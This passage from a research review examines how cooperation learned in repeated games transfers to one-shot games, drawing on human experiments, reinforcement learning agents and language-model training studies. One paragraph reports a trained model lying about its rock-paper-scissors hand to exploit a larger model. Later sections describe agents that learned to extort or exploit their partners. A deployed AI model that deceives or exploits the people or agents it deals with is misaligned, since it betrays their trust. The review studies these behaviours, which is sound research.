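People who started the session with short games also cooperated at a rate of about 40% in their first round, though they had not yet played any long games. The 40% rate after long games is therefore not clear evidence that cooperation carried over. Arechar and colleagues suggest that daily life had the same effect on the people who started with short games as the long games had on the others. They also acknowledge that people may choose more or less at random until they learn what pays. Under either explanation, practice in long games added nothing detectable to the untrained rate. Over the whole set of short games, people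 who had played long games first even cooperated less, perhaps because the contrast made it more obvious that cooperating no longer paid.

Duffy and Ochs (2009), as summarised by Arechar and colleagues, also found that cooperation survived briefly and then disappeared. They moved people from fixed partners to a new partner every round, which is close to moving them from a repeated game to a series of one-shot games. Fréchette and Yuksel instead changed the payoffs so that cooperation was no longer worthwhile, and it again lingered briefly. In trust games, Bohnet and Huck (2004) found no carry-over, according to Peysakhovich and Rand. People who had played repeatedly with one partner behaved no differently in a later one-shot game from people who had played with strangers.

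Arechar's participants played a dictator game before the other games, and 70% of them gave something. These givers later cooperated more than non-givers in the short games, but not in the long ones. How much someone cooperates when retaliation is possible is therefore a poor guide to how generous they are.

### Carry-over where cooperation can still pay

Cooperation lasted longer in an experiment where it remained worthwhile after the switch. In *Dynamic influences on cooperation in a social dilemma* (Bruin, Dekker and Groot, 2019), 166 students played three games of seven rounds in pairs, with a chat box. In each round, both players divided 150 units between a private investment and a joint project. If their combined investment in the project reached an undisclosed threshold, each received a bonus of 250,000 experimental euros. Roughly half the students kept the same partner throughout the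 first game, and the rest met a new partner every round. About half of each group then switched to the other arrangement for the second and third games.

The threshold was 198 units in the first game and 158 in the second. Among students who changed partners every round in the second game, those who had kept one partner in the first game earned 87% of the profit that efficient cooperation would have brought, compared with 71% for those who had changed partners from the beginning. Cooperative messages made up 83% of all messages among students who had started with one partner and 65% among the others.

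In the third game the threshold rose to 238, and the gap between the same two groups shrank to five points (72% against 67%), which could easily be chance. Bruin and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the greater risk of cooperating. But all the students played the three games in the same order, so the advantage may have worn off with time.

This game is closer to a stag hunt than to a Prisoner's Dilemma. With the first threshold, if both players put 99 units into the project, each earns 301,000. A player who puts in nothing while the partner puts in 99 earns 199,500, because the project fails. Students with a steady first partner may therefore have learned to trust people and to agree on numbers quickly, without becoming more willing to lose money for a stranger.

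### Habits, beliefs and preferences

Experience in a repeated game could affect one-shot behaviour in several ways. People might keep cooperating out of habit, without considering whether it still benefits them. They might expect strangers to cooperate and want to cooperate in return. Or they might come to care more about what others receive, like the agent in the first section that values its partner's points.

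The recipient in a dictator game makes no decision, so dictators cannot be giving more because they expect the recipient to cooperate. They may still give more if they think the recipient is a generous person who would have done the same. To make this less likely, Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the study online with 237 people and told them that the recipient had taken no part in the earlier games. Participants gave 27.4% after playing with partners who used tit-for-tat and 16.5% after playing with partners who always defected, so expectations about the partner's behaviour cannot explain the whole effect.

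Expectations did change, however. In the Harvard experiment, trustors from the long games expected trustees to return nearly 50% more than trustors from the short games expected. This could explain part of the carry-over in games where the partner makes a choice.

Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021), in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, measured beliefs and preferences separately. In their main experiment, 272 people in fixed groups of four played two public goods games side by side for 20 periods. In some groups, one of the games had a rule that anyone who contributed less than a minimum lost all their earnings from that game for the period. The researchers set the minimum at the full 20 points for some of these groups and let the others vote on it. The control groups played the same two games without any rule, so the experiment compares enforced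 with unenforced cooperation, both in repeated games.

The rule raised contributions in the other, unregulated game by a little over 3 points out of 20, about a third of its effect in the regulated game. Everyone then played a one-shot public goods game with strangers and no rule. Engl and colleagues measured beliefs by paying participants for accurate predictions of what the others would contribute. They measured preferences by asking how much each person would contribute at every possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20, so participants' expectations could not affect these answers.

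People who had experienced the rule expected more from strangers and were willing to give more at any given level of generosity from others. A pure reflex is an unlikely explanation, because filling in 21 separate answers takes some thought. Actual contributions to strangers were reliably higher after a rule that the group had voted on, but the increase after an imposed rule could have been due to chance.

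The experiment gave the habit explanation only weak support. Participants with higher cognitive reflection scores showed less carry-over when the researchers imposed the full minimum, but the other treatments showed no clear pattern. In a follow-up, groups voted by majority between no minimum and the full 20 points. Nearly all of them chose the full minimum and contributed accordingly, yet contributions in the unregulated game rose by only 0.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This result is unexplained. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the extra cooperation also did not lead to more trust in the trust games that followed.

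### Whether one game brings another to mind

A habit learned in one game doesn't obviously apply to another. A dictator game has no simultaneous choice, no partner's move to copy and no action called A. To carry cooperation over, a person has to see that giving away money is the same kind of act as choosing A in the repeated game, and noticing this may take effort. If it does, reflective people should show more carry-over, and the effect would come from reasoning by analogy.

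Defenders of the hypothesis can point out that the less reflective students in *Habits of Virtue* showed more carry-over, which is the opposite of what this objection predicts. Among the same students, those who gave more in the dictator game also tended to contribute more to the public good. People may thus treat different kinds of giving as one kind of behaviour without working out the connection.

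Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand argue in *From good institutions to good norms* that a habit of helping gives people no reason to punish selfishness, whereas a changed view of what is acceptable does. In their experiment, 516 people online played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three. Some groups faced random inspections and fines for contributing less than the maximum. Inspections raised contributions from 46% to 83%, and giving in a later dictator game from 25.3% to 32.4%, but had no direct effect on punishment, which favours the habit explanation. By the same argument, though, the extra punishment in *Habits of Virtue* suggests that people had changed their view of how others ought to behave.

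The fines in this experiment were also too small to make cooperation the selfish choice. Even with the most frequent inspections, withholding a point saved at least 0.5 points and added only 0.3 points to the expected fine. If participants formed a habit, they formed it by doing what the others in their group did.

### The dispute over time pressure

Much of the other evidence for the hypothesis comes from experiments that hurry people. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (2014) recounts that Rand, Greene and Nowak found more cooperation when conditions encouraged intuition than when they encouraged reflection. Later attempts had mixed results, and Peysakhovich and Rand themselves cite three studies that found no effect.

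Much of the disagreement concerns people who miss the deadline. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018) explain in *Is intuition really cooperative?* that many participants did so in the most influential studies, and that the effect appeared only when the analysis excluded them. Excluding them can create an apparent effect even if the deadline changed nobody's choice. Suppose that defectors generally take longer to decide, as they did in the experiment by Arechar and colleagues, where defecting took 1.69 seconds on average and cooperating 1.40. Removing slow participants from the hurried group then removes mostly defectors, which makes the group look more cooperative. But keeping the slow participants could hide a real effect, because people who ignored the deadline may have deliberated as long as they liked.

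Improved tests by Isler and colleagues supported the hypothesis. Stagnaro and colleagues also cite Rand's meta-analysis of 51 studies, in which prompting people to deliberate reduced cooperation in games where cooperating could not increase their own payoff. In *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (2014), hurried participants contributed more even when the experimenters presented the game as a competition that contributors could not win.

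Another reply is that the hypothesis does not predict that everyone cooperates by intuition. According to *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* (2019), people's intuitions favour whichever behaviour has served them well, so people used to being exploited should defect by intuition. This is a fair reading of the theory, but it can fit a null result in almost any sample unless researchers measure or control what participants are used to. *Habits of Virtue* controlled this, so it is better evidence for the hypothesis than most time-pressure studies, although it relied on test scores to identify intuitive people.

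### Learned cooperation or learned defection

*Habits of Virtue* had no control group that went straight to the one-shot games, so the gap between the two conditions could mean that long games made people more generous, that short games made them less generous, or both. Peysakhovich and Rand expected untrained people in countries with strong institutions, such as the United States, to behave much like those who had played the long games. If they are right, most of the effect in their American samples came from people learning to defect in the short games.

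Two of the other experiments suggest the same conclusion. In the experiment by Arechar and colleagues, participants offered about 25 points out of 100 in the dictator game before the repeated games and about 19 afterwards, regardless of the order they had played in. Some of that decline may come from playing the dictator game a second time, since no group played it twice without the repeated games in between. In the experiment by Engl and colleagues, willingness to match others' contributions fell sharply in the groups without a rule, which had watched cooperation decay over 20 periods, but stayed level or fell slightly in the groups with a rule. Enforcement seems to have preserved people's existing willingness to cooperate.

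None of these experiments clearly shows that practicing cooperation raises one-shot generosity above its starting level. They give better evidence that an environment where defection is common lowers it.

### How long it lasts, and what it says about machines

The researchers measured all these effects within a single session. The first stage of *Habits of Virtue* took less than 20 minutes, and the one-shot games followed immediately. Stagnaro and colleagues found a hint that even a short interruption may weaken the effect. When the dictator game came directly after the public goods game, inspections raised giving from 25.2% to 36.8%, but when a punishment game came in between, they raised it only from 25.5% to 28.1%. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance.

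Carry-over probably fades more because of feedback than because of the passage of time. Participants in *Habits of Virtue* did not learn the results of their one-shot choices until the end, so they could not discover that selfishness paid better. Those in the short games of Arechar and colleagues saw the result of every round, and their cooperation soon collapsed. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* (2022) reports a similar pattern within repeated games, where people cooperated more at the start of each new game and then shifted towards whatever their partner was doing. Peysakhovich and Rand argue that short-lived carry-over can still matter outside the laboratory, because daily life keeps renewing the habit and early cooperation can lead a group into lasting cooperation.

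These experiments are only loosely comparable to machine training. The participants already had about two decades or more of social experience, so some 50 rounds could change their behaviour only slightly. An agent that starts from scratch learns only from its training games, which could shape its behaviour much more strongly but also teach it a rule that makes no sense elsewhere. A language model is more like the participants because it has learned from a great deal of human writing before its first round, and it is similarly unclear whether its cooperation came from the games.

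People also kept learning during the test. An agent with fixed parameters can adapt only if its policy already responds to what it observes, so misplaced cooperation that a person drops after a few rounds could persist in such an agent. The participants could also read that the rules had changed, but an agent that observes only the last moves doesn't get that information.

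## What reinforcement learning in repeated games teaches

Unlike the people in these experiments, an agent trained from scratch starts with no cooperative habits, so it can carry cooperation over to a one-shot game only if training produces it first. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays many games and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned more points than expected. When two agents learn a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma this way, each rewarded only for its own points, they usually end up defecting in every round. Researchers have to add something to the training to get cooperation, and what they add affects which cooperative behavior the agents learn and could carry over to other games.

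### Why self-interested learners drift to defection

Repetition makes cooperation worthwhile only if the partner responds to it, and an untrained partner doesn't. Suppose two agents start by choosing at random, each cooperating half the time. Defecting earns an agent 5 points instead of 3 when its partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 when its partner defects, an average gain of 1.5 points per round. Because an agent's choice doesn't affect what its partner does in later rounds, reinforcement learning makes both agents defect more often.

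Now suppose the partner is more likely to cooperate after the agent has cooperated than after it has defected, by a margin *d*. While the agent still chooses at random, each time the partner cooperates is worth an average of 3.5 points to it. If it gives the next round a weight of 0.9 (a discount factor, which plays the same role as a continuation probability), cooperating pays when

0.9 × 3.5 × *d* > 1.5,

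so *d* must exceed about 0.48. Two untrained networks are unlikely to start with such a large margin, and neither has much reason to develop one. Rewarding a partner for cooperating costs points now, and it pays off only if the partner's later behaviour depends on it. Once both agents always defect, an agent that tries cooperating gets 0 instead of 1, so they remain stuck.

The learning rule also leaves out a harmful effect of defecting. When an agent defects against a cooperative partner, its update includes the 2 extra points, but not the fact that the partner's next update will make the partner less cooperative. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that standard methods treat the other agent as a fixed part of the environment, which is wrong when both are learning.

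Reinforcement learning can also sustain cooperation. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that keep a table of how many points they expect from each action after each possible outcome of the previous round. Two copies share one table and usually choose the action with the higher estimate. Both always defecting and Pavlov can persist under this training. Pavlov is a policy that cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

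The copies can move from constant defection to Pavlov if the table starts with optimistic estimates for cooperating. Repeated mutual defection lowers the estimated value of defecting until cooperating looks better, and both copies then switch in the same round. At first they return to defecting after each round of mutual cooperation, but the estimated value of doing so also falls, and they settle into Pavlov.

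This route depends on the shared table, because an agent that switched alone would be exploited. It also depends on the payoffs. Pavlov persists only if the discount factor exceeds (T − R) / (R − P). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this threshold is 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. If both copies choose entirely at random while learning, always defecting is the only policy that persists, consistent with the calculation above.

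Tit-for-tat cannot persist under this training either. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects once. If the other retaliates, the two take turns exploiting each other, while forgiving would restore mutual cooperation. Forgiving earns more whenever the discount factor is above 2/3, and below 2/3 the agent would earn more by doing something other than steady cooperation.

### Language models lose the cooperation they start with

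Language models often cooperate before any training on games, so they might avoid this outcome. Piche and colleagues tested this by training models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in self-play, rewarding each player for its own points over ten rounds. The first of their three environments was a Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. They called the actions A and B and did not mention the game's name.

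In the second, Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls in every round. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points to an agent, both agents can see all the values, and they value at least one type of item differently. Each agent requests a number of hats, books and balls. If the two request more of an item than there is, they split it in proportion to their requests.

In the third, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins. Each agent receives a rock-paper-scissors hand hidden from the other, and a coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The agents send one message each, make their requests, and then see each other's hands. If both request all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to one agent and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the agent with the losing hand requests none, its partner gets 100 points and the average rises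 to 50. The agent with the losing hand gives up 5 points this way, and gains overall only if its partner does the same when their positions are reversed.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model's score started above 1 point per round, the score for mutual defection, and gradually fell to that level. In the other two environments, Qwen models improved briefly before collapsing into greedy play, while Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and became greedy without improving first. Agents in Trust-and-Split told the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins.

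Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi got the same result in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), using a small Gemma model in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two learners trained on their own points ended up earning 1.00 each per round.

Piche and colleagues found no difference when they varied the game's length at random instead of fixing it at ten rounds. The defection therefore does not seem to come from backward induction, which favours defecting when the length is fixed. Their discount factor in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 0.9, far above the 0.5 needed to sustain cooperation with an unforgiving partner, so cooperation could have been stable, but the agents did not learn it.

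They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to gain at the larger model's expense. When it held scissors against rock, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, the Qwen model began to gain at that model's expense after about 150 steps. More capable models might not believe such a crude lie, but the experiment shows that self-interested training can teach an agent to exploit a cooperative partner.

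### Advantage Alignment

One remedy is to change the reward, for example by adding moral terms. Another is opponent shaping, which trains an agent to account for how its behaviour affects what its partner learns. LOLA, an early opponent-shaping method introduced in 2018, calculates how an agent's actions will change its partner's next learning update. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts the researchers' surprise when LOLA agents rediscovered tit-for-tat in a game where independently trained agents had kept defecting.

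LOLA's computing requirements grow with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. It relies on a quantity called the advantage, which is how many more points a player earned from a given round onwards than it earned on average in comparable games. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment uses this sum instead:

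own advantage now + βγ × (partner's advantage now) × (discounted sum of own past advantages).

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning, which led to defection when used alone. In the second term, the partner's advantage measures whether the partner did better or worse than usual after the action. The sum of past advantages measures how well earlier rounds went for the agent, with more weight on recent ones. The discount factor is γ, and β sets the strength of the second term.

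When earlier rounds have gone well for the agent, the second term favours actions that help the partner. When they have gone badly, it favours actions that hurt the partner. For example, take the values used for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a β of 0.5 and a γ of 0.9, and suppose that defecting now has an advantage of +2 for the agent and −3 for its partner. If the agent's advantage in the only earlier round was +2, the second term is

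0.5 × 0.9 × (−3) × (0.9 × 2) = −2.43.

The total is −0.43, so training makes defection less likely. If the advantage in the earlier round was −2, the second term becomes +2.43 and the total becomes 4.43, so defection becomes more likely.

This should influence the partner because the partner's own moves helped determine how those earlier rounds went. The method assumes that the partner tends to choose actions it expects to score well. If good results for the partner follow its helpful moves, it will expect more from those moves and repeat them. The agent helps its partner only to get more points for itself. Unlike one of the agents in the first section, it doesn't value the partner's points, because the same update favours hurting the partner after bad rounds.

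The agent needs access to its partner's rewards during training but not afterward. In half of the training games, Piche and colleagues drew the partner from a store of the agent's earlier versions to keep the agent from adapting only to its latest copies.

They trained a Qwen model eight times in each environment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents cooperated with their copies and with a program that always cooperates. Against a program that always defects, they lost the first round and then defected. The other two environments gave these average scores per round, with the first-named player's score first:

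| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Defector and defector | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment and its copy | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

The Advantage Alignment agents did much better with each other than defectors did and lost far less to defectors than unconditional cooperators did. When Piche and colleagues trained a new self-interested agent against fixed Advantage Alignment agents in Trust-and-Split, it learned to cooperate because it could not earn more by exploiting them.

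When the alignment term was removed by setting β to zero, with everything else unchanged, the average score in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 2.96 to 1.0, and all three runs became greedy. Scores also fell from 111.4 to 83.5 in Split No-Comm and from 41.3 to 29.0 in Trust-and-Split. The store of earlier versions was therefore not enough by itself, but it did matter in Split No-Comm, where removing it reduced the score to 82.7.

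Even with the full method, 2 of the 8 runs turned greedy in both Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, and one run was unstable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The averages in the table therefore combine greedy agents with non-greedy ones. If the two greedy runs in Trust-and-Split earned 27.5 points with their copies, the other six must have averaged about 46 out of a possible 50.

The same correction affects the finding that the agents partly exploit unconditional cooperators. If the greedy runs scored the same as the defectors in the table, the other six runs would have earned about 43 points in Trust-and-Split and the cooperators about 44, so those runs would not have exploited the cooperators. In Split No-Comm, the corrected scores are about 131 for the six runs and 114 for the cooperators, so even the successful runs seem to have exploited cooperators there.

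The method may also be hard to apply elsewhere. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on a model from another family, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the original small-network version and could not reproduce its Prisoner's Dilemma result in any of six runs. They had no released code for that experiment, so their reconstruction may be at fault. The code for the language model version is public.

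### Training against varied partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got cooperation without using an update rule that accounts for the partner's learning. They trained small neural networks to maximize their own points in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, a player got 2 points for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's score for the round by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2.

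Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against a simple program. A program consisted of the five probabilities described in the first section, all drawn at random between 0 and 1. The networks could work out who they were playing only from their partner's moves.

The researchers trained networks with A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and with Predictive Policy Improvement. The second method trains a network to predict how a game will continue, then favours actions that lead to better scores in simulations of the next 15 rounds. Networks trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other, in results averaged over ten runs.

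Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection instead. In one, the researchers told the networks at the start of each game whether they were facing another learner or a program, and gave them the program's probabilities. In the other, they trained the networks only against each other.

Weis and colleagues explain these results by testing each step of the process separately. First, networks trained only against random programs learned to identify how a partner responds and adapt to it within a single game, with their parameters fixed. Defecting is the best response to most of these programs. If future rounds count almost fully, cooperating with a program that reacts only to its partner's last move is better than defecting only if the program is at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Only about one in eight random programs of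 this kind meets that condition.

An agent that adapts to its partner can be extorted. The partner cooperates just often enough to make cooperation the agent's best response, while keeping the larger share of the points. When Weis and colleagues trained a new network against a fixed adaptive one, the new network learned to extort it. The new network earned about 0.9 points per round with Predictive Policy Improvement and 1.25 with A2C, compared with 1 point each under mutual cooperation.

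Finally, they trained two extorting networks against each other. Each adapted to the other's pressure by cooperating more as the game went on, and further training strengthened this tendency. With A2C, however, some pairs that had moved towards cooperation later fell back into mutual defection.

This account also explains why the two changes to the training prevented cooperation. A network doesn't need to learn from its partner's moves if it is told that the partner is another learner, or if it never meets the random programs. Its partner then cannot influence it by cooperating or retaliating.

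Weis and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, because the models already adapt to what they read and train on varied material. When Piche and colleagues trained language models without the alignment term, the models became greedy even against earlier versions of themselves. For varied partners to help, they may need to differ more than earlier versions of the same model do.

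### Influencing a partner in order to exploit it

An agent that can influence what its partner learns may use that influence to exploit the partner rather than to bring about cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one language model to influence another, which updated after every 20-round game. The first model updated only after every five games, so its training rewarded it for how its behaviour affected its partner's learning. It ended up earning 3.96 points per round out of a maximum of 4, while its partner earned 0.10. The result was almost the same in games of 50 and 100 rounds. The two models cooperated when the researchers raised the first model's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, which removed its reason to exploit a cooperative partner.

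Lee and colleagues trained a network to produce a learning rule, the procedure that changes an agent's policy after each 20-round match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents using this rule cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds. Against an ordinary learner, an agent using the rule ended up cooperating only 16.4% of the time, while its partner cooperated 92.9% of the time. When the rule played itself, the researchers rewarded it for the average of both players' points, so the cooperation between copies was not purely self-interested.

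They then used the same rule, without training it further, in repeated versions of the stag hunt and Chicken, a game in which two aggressive players get the worst outcome. Pairs of agents using the rule averaged 3.79 points in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation gives 4, and 2.92 in Chicken, where it gives 3. This shows transfer of a learning procedure rather than a policy, since each agent started with a random policy and had 50 matches to learn the new game. Every match still had 20 rounds, so players could reward and punish each other.

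### What a conditional policy does without a history

The successful methods all produce agents whose cooperation depends on how their partner behaves. In one Prisoner's Dilemma game, an Advantage Alignment agent defected in the round after its partner did, then cooperated again once its partner resumed cooperating. The networks trained by Weis and colleagues mostly defected against programs that didn't reciprocate. Policies like these suit two-player games because, as *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) notes, only one opponent could have defected, so an agent can direct its punishment at that opponent.

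An agent that responds to past moves needs a separate rule for the first move, when there are none, like the separate first-round probability in the random programs. Training sets this rule according to how the rest of the game tends to go. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of the usual Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner that cooperates until the agent defects, then defects in every later round. Cooperating throughout earns 30 points. Defecting throughout earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Against a partner that always defects, opening with cooperation earns just 1 point less than opening with defection. An agent rewarded only for its own points can learn to open with cooperation because it has nine more rounds in which to benefit.

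A one-shot game starts with the same empty history as a repeated game but has no later rounds. The networks trained by Weis and colleagues had no cue to distinguish the two, because their only inputs were the moves and rewards so far. This is an extreme case of the uncertainty in the evolutionary models. If the experimenters stopped a game after one round, a network would still make its usual opening move. If that move was cooperative, we could not infer from it what the network would do if its inputs indicated that there were no later rounds.

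A language model can read that a game will last only one round. But in Split No-Comm, for example, the agents always read that the game had multiple rounds and that their goal was to maximise their total points over the whole game. They had no opportunity to learn how to respond to different instructions, as they might have if their training had included one-shot games. A trained model that cooperated in a one-shot game might be repeating its usual opening move or behaving as it did before the game training, so researchers would again need an untrained control.

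Piche and colleagues and Weis and colleagues both show that training can produce cooperation with partners who can retaliate. Neither paper reports, in its main results or appendices, testing a trained agent in a one-shot game, a game with an announced last round or a different dilemma. Piche and colleagues trained separate agents for each of their three environments and tested them in the same environment with different partners. Their experiment with Olmo 3, which they describe as a test of transfer, tested whether the training method worked on another model. Weis and colleagues changed the partners and the training conditions, but their agents always played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

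## Moral rewards in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, tested on other games

Changing the reward is a more direct way to stop learners drifting into defection than shaping what their partners learn. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) did this with a language model and then had the trained model play different games, which the studies in the last section did not do.

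The researchers fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earned 3 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The actions had neutral names so that the model could not pick the one that sounded kinder. Training lasted 1,000 episodes. In some runs the partner was a program playing tit-for-tat, and in others a second language model learning at the same time.

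### Four rewards

Tennant and colleagues compared a selfish reward with three moral ones. The deontological reward reflects the view that some acts break a rule whatever their results, and the utilitarian reward reflects the view that only the total result matters. The third moral reward combines the selfish and deontological rewards.

With these payoffs, cooperating always costs the agent 1 point and gives its partner 3, whatever the partner does in that round. (It is the game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 from the evolutionary models, with 1 point added to every payoff.) It is therefore easy to work out how much each reward favours cooperating over defecting in a single round:

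| Reward | Formula | Gain from cooperating if the partner last cooperated | Gain from cooperating if the partner last defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own points | −1 | −1 |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting on a partner who last cooperated, otherwise 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | Own points + partner's points | +2 | +2 |
| Mixed | Own points, minus 3 for defecting on a partner who last cooperated | +2 | −1 |

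The utilitarian reward favours cooperating in every round, even with a partner who always defects. The mixed reward favours copying the partner's last move (tit-for-tat). The deontological reward doesn't depend on how the agent treats a defector, so tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both earn a perfect score of zero.

As in the first section, a high reward therefore doesn't show what the model has learned. In this game, an agent that maximises joint points and an agent that always cooperates make the same moves and earn the same utilitarian reward, even if the partner changes its behaviour, so they can only be told apart in a different game.

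### Each move earns its own reward

In most reinforcement learning on repeated games, an action gets credit for points that arrive later. For example, an agent that defects against tit-for-tat loses points in the next round, and the training algorithm counts part of that loss against the defection. Tennant and colleagues' formulas, however, include only the points or the penalty from the current move.

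The training software also suggests this. Tennant and colleagues used TRL, an open-source library for training language models by reinforcement learning. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a training step takes a list of prompts, a list of the model's answers, and one reward for each answer. Here the prompt describes the game and its recent history, and the answer is a move. Any discounting applies across the pieces of text within one answer, not across rounds. A programmer could add points from later rounds to a move's reward before passing it to the library, but the published formulas don't do this.

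If this reading is right, the model played a repeated game with the incentives of a one-shot game. Its prompts showed what its partner had done, and tit-for-tat did retaliate, but the reward for a move did not include the retaliation it provoked.

This explains why the selfish agent learned to defect against tit-for-tat. That would be a mistake for an agent that counts later rounds, since steady cooperation with tit-for-tat earns 30 points over ten rounds and constant defection earns 13. By the formulas in the first section, the required continuation probability is (4 − 3) / (4 − 1), or 1/3, against a partner who never forgives. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation also beats alternating when the probability is above (4 − 3) / (3 − 0), again 1/3. But when the agent chooses a move, its previous move has already determined what tit-for-tat will do that round. Defecting then adds 1 point,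 so it is correct if only that round counts.

So the selfish run is poor evidence that language models fail to learn reciprocity from repeated play. It mostly confirms that a learner defects when each round is scored separately. The self-interested models trained by Piche and colleagues are better evidence of such a failure, because they became greedy even though their rewards included later rounds.

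The morally trained agents learned to cooperate because the utilitarian reward favoured cooperation by 2 points in each round taken alone, not because someone would punish them later. The reward would favour cooperation by the same 2 points in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so an agent that kept cooperating there would be doing what its training had always rewarded. That would be useful if the goal is a cooperative agent, but it would be little evidence of whether cooperation that depends on the threat of retaliation continues once the threat is gone.

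### Four new games

Tennant and colleagues tested the trained agents on four other two-player games. Each had two actions, a table of payoffs and repeated rounds.

The other games included the stag hunt and Chicken. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers, so the difficulty is agreeing on one, and neither choice is cooperative in any ordinary sense. In Defective Coordination, both players do best when both choose the action that corresponds to defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

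Defective Coordination is the most informative of the four games for the utilitarian agent. In an illustrative version, two players who both defect get 4 points each, two who both cooperate get 1 each, and players who choose differently get nothing. The joint total is therefore 8 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation, so an agent that wants the highest joint total should defect unless it is more than 80% sure that its partner will cooperate. Against a partner who defects half the time, defecting produces an average of 4 joint points per round and cooperating produces 1.

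The agent trained on joint points almost always cooperated, even in games where this lowered joint points. It seems to have learned an action, roughly "choose the option in the cooperative position", rather than to maximise joint points, which would have led it to change its move in those games. The action had maximised joint points in every round of training, so nothing in the training had corrected it.

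Another possible explanation is that the model learned to care about joint points but couldn't find the best move. A model this small can easily misread a payoff table, and its training never required it to read one carefully because the same four numbers came up each time. The model may also have expected its partner to cooperate. An agent that fully expects this in Defective Coordination should cooperate too, because matching beats not matching, but this explanation fails once the partner's moves show otherwise. Either way, the result doesn't support the idea that the model learned a general concern for joint points.

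Tennant (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, a blog post about the paper of the same name, reports that the deontological reward generalised better than the utilitarian one. This may reflect how the rewards are defined more than what the agents learned. The deontological rule forbids one action after one kind of history, so an agent that always cooperates never breaks it, whatever the payoffs. The action that meets the utilitarian standard differs between games. If two agents, one trained on each reward, both always cooperated, the deontological agent would therefore appear to generalise better.

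*MoralReason* (2025), a paper on training models to reason within a moral framework, argues that the long training and the similarity between the training and test games make it hard to prove that the model generalised. The test games did share the training game's format of two players, two actions, a payoff table and repeated rounds, although the payoffs and the best actions changed. The objection is strongest for games like the stag hunt, where a fixed cooperative habit and a concern for joint points lead to the same action against a cooperative partner. It matters less for Defective Coordination, where they can lead to different actions.

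### New names, swapped names and missing information

Tennant and colleagues also changed the names of the actions. Some tests used names that had not appeared in training, and others swapped the familiar names, so that the word for cooperating now meant defecting. The swap reveals whether an agent has only learned to choose a particular word, like the one in the first section that always chooses A.

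New names are a weaker check. They prevent the model from repeating a familiar word, but it could still choose by position, for example by taking the first action described. Even an agent that passes both checks in the Prisoner's Dilemma might only have learned to recognise the cooperative row of a table. It would then cooperate under any names, but choose wrongly in Defective Coordination.

Other tests reworded the prompt or took information out of it. Some prompts gave no payoffs, so the agent couldn't calculate which action would maximise joint points. A strong preference for one action would then have to come from the name, the rest of the wording, or a tendency the model had before training. Some prompts left out the history of moves, so the agent couldn't tell whether defecting would break the deontological rule, which depends on the partner's last move.

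However, the model was never told that the game would be played only once or that the current round was the last. A prompt without a history resembles the first round of a repeated game at least as much as a one-shot game. The tests therefore change the dilemma, change the labels and remove some information, but they do not cover the case in which defection is safe because nobody can respond to it.

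### Retraining selfish agents

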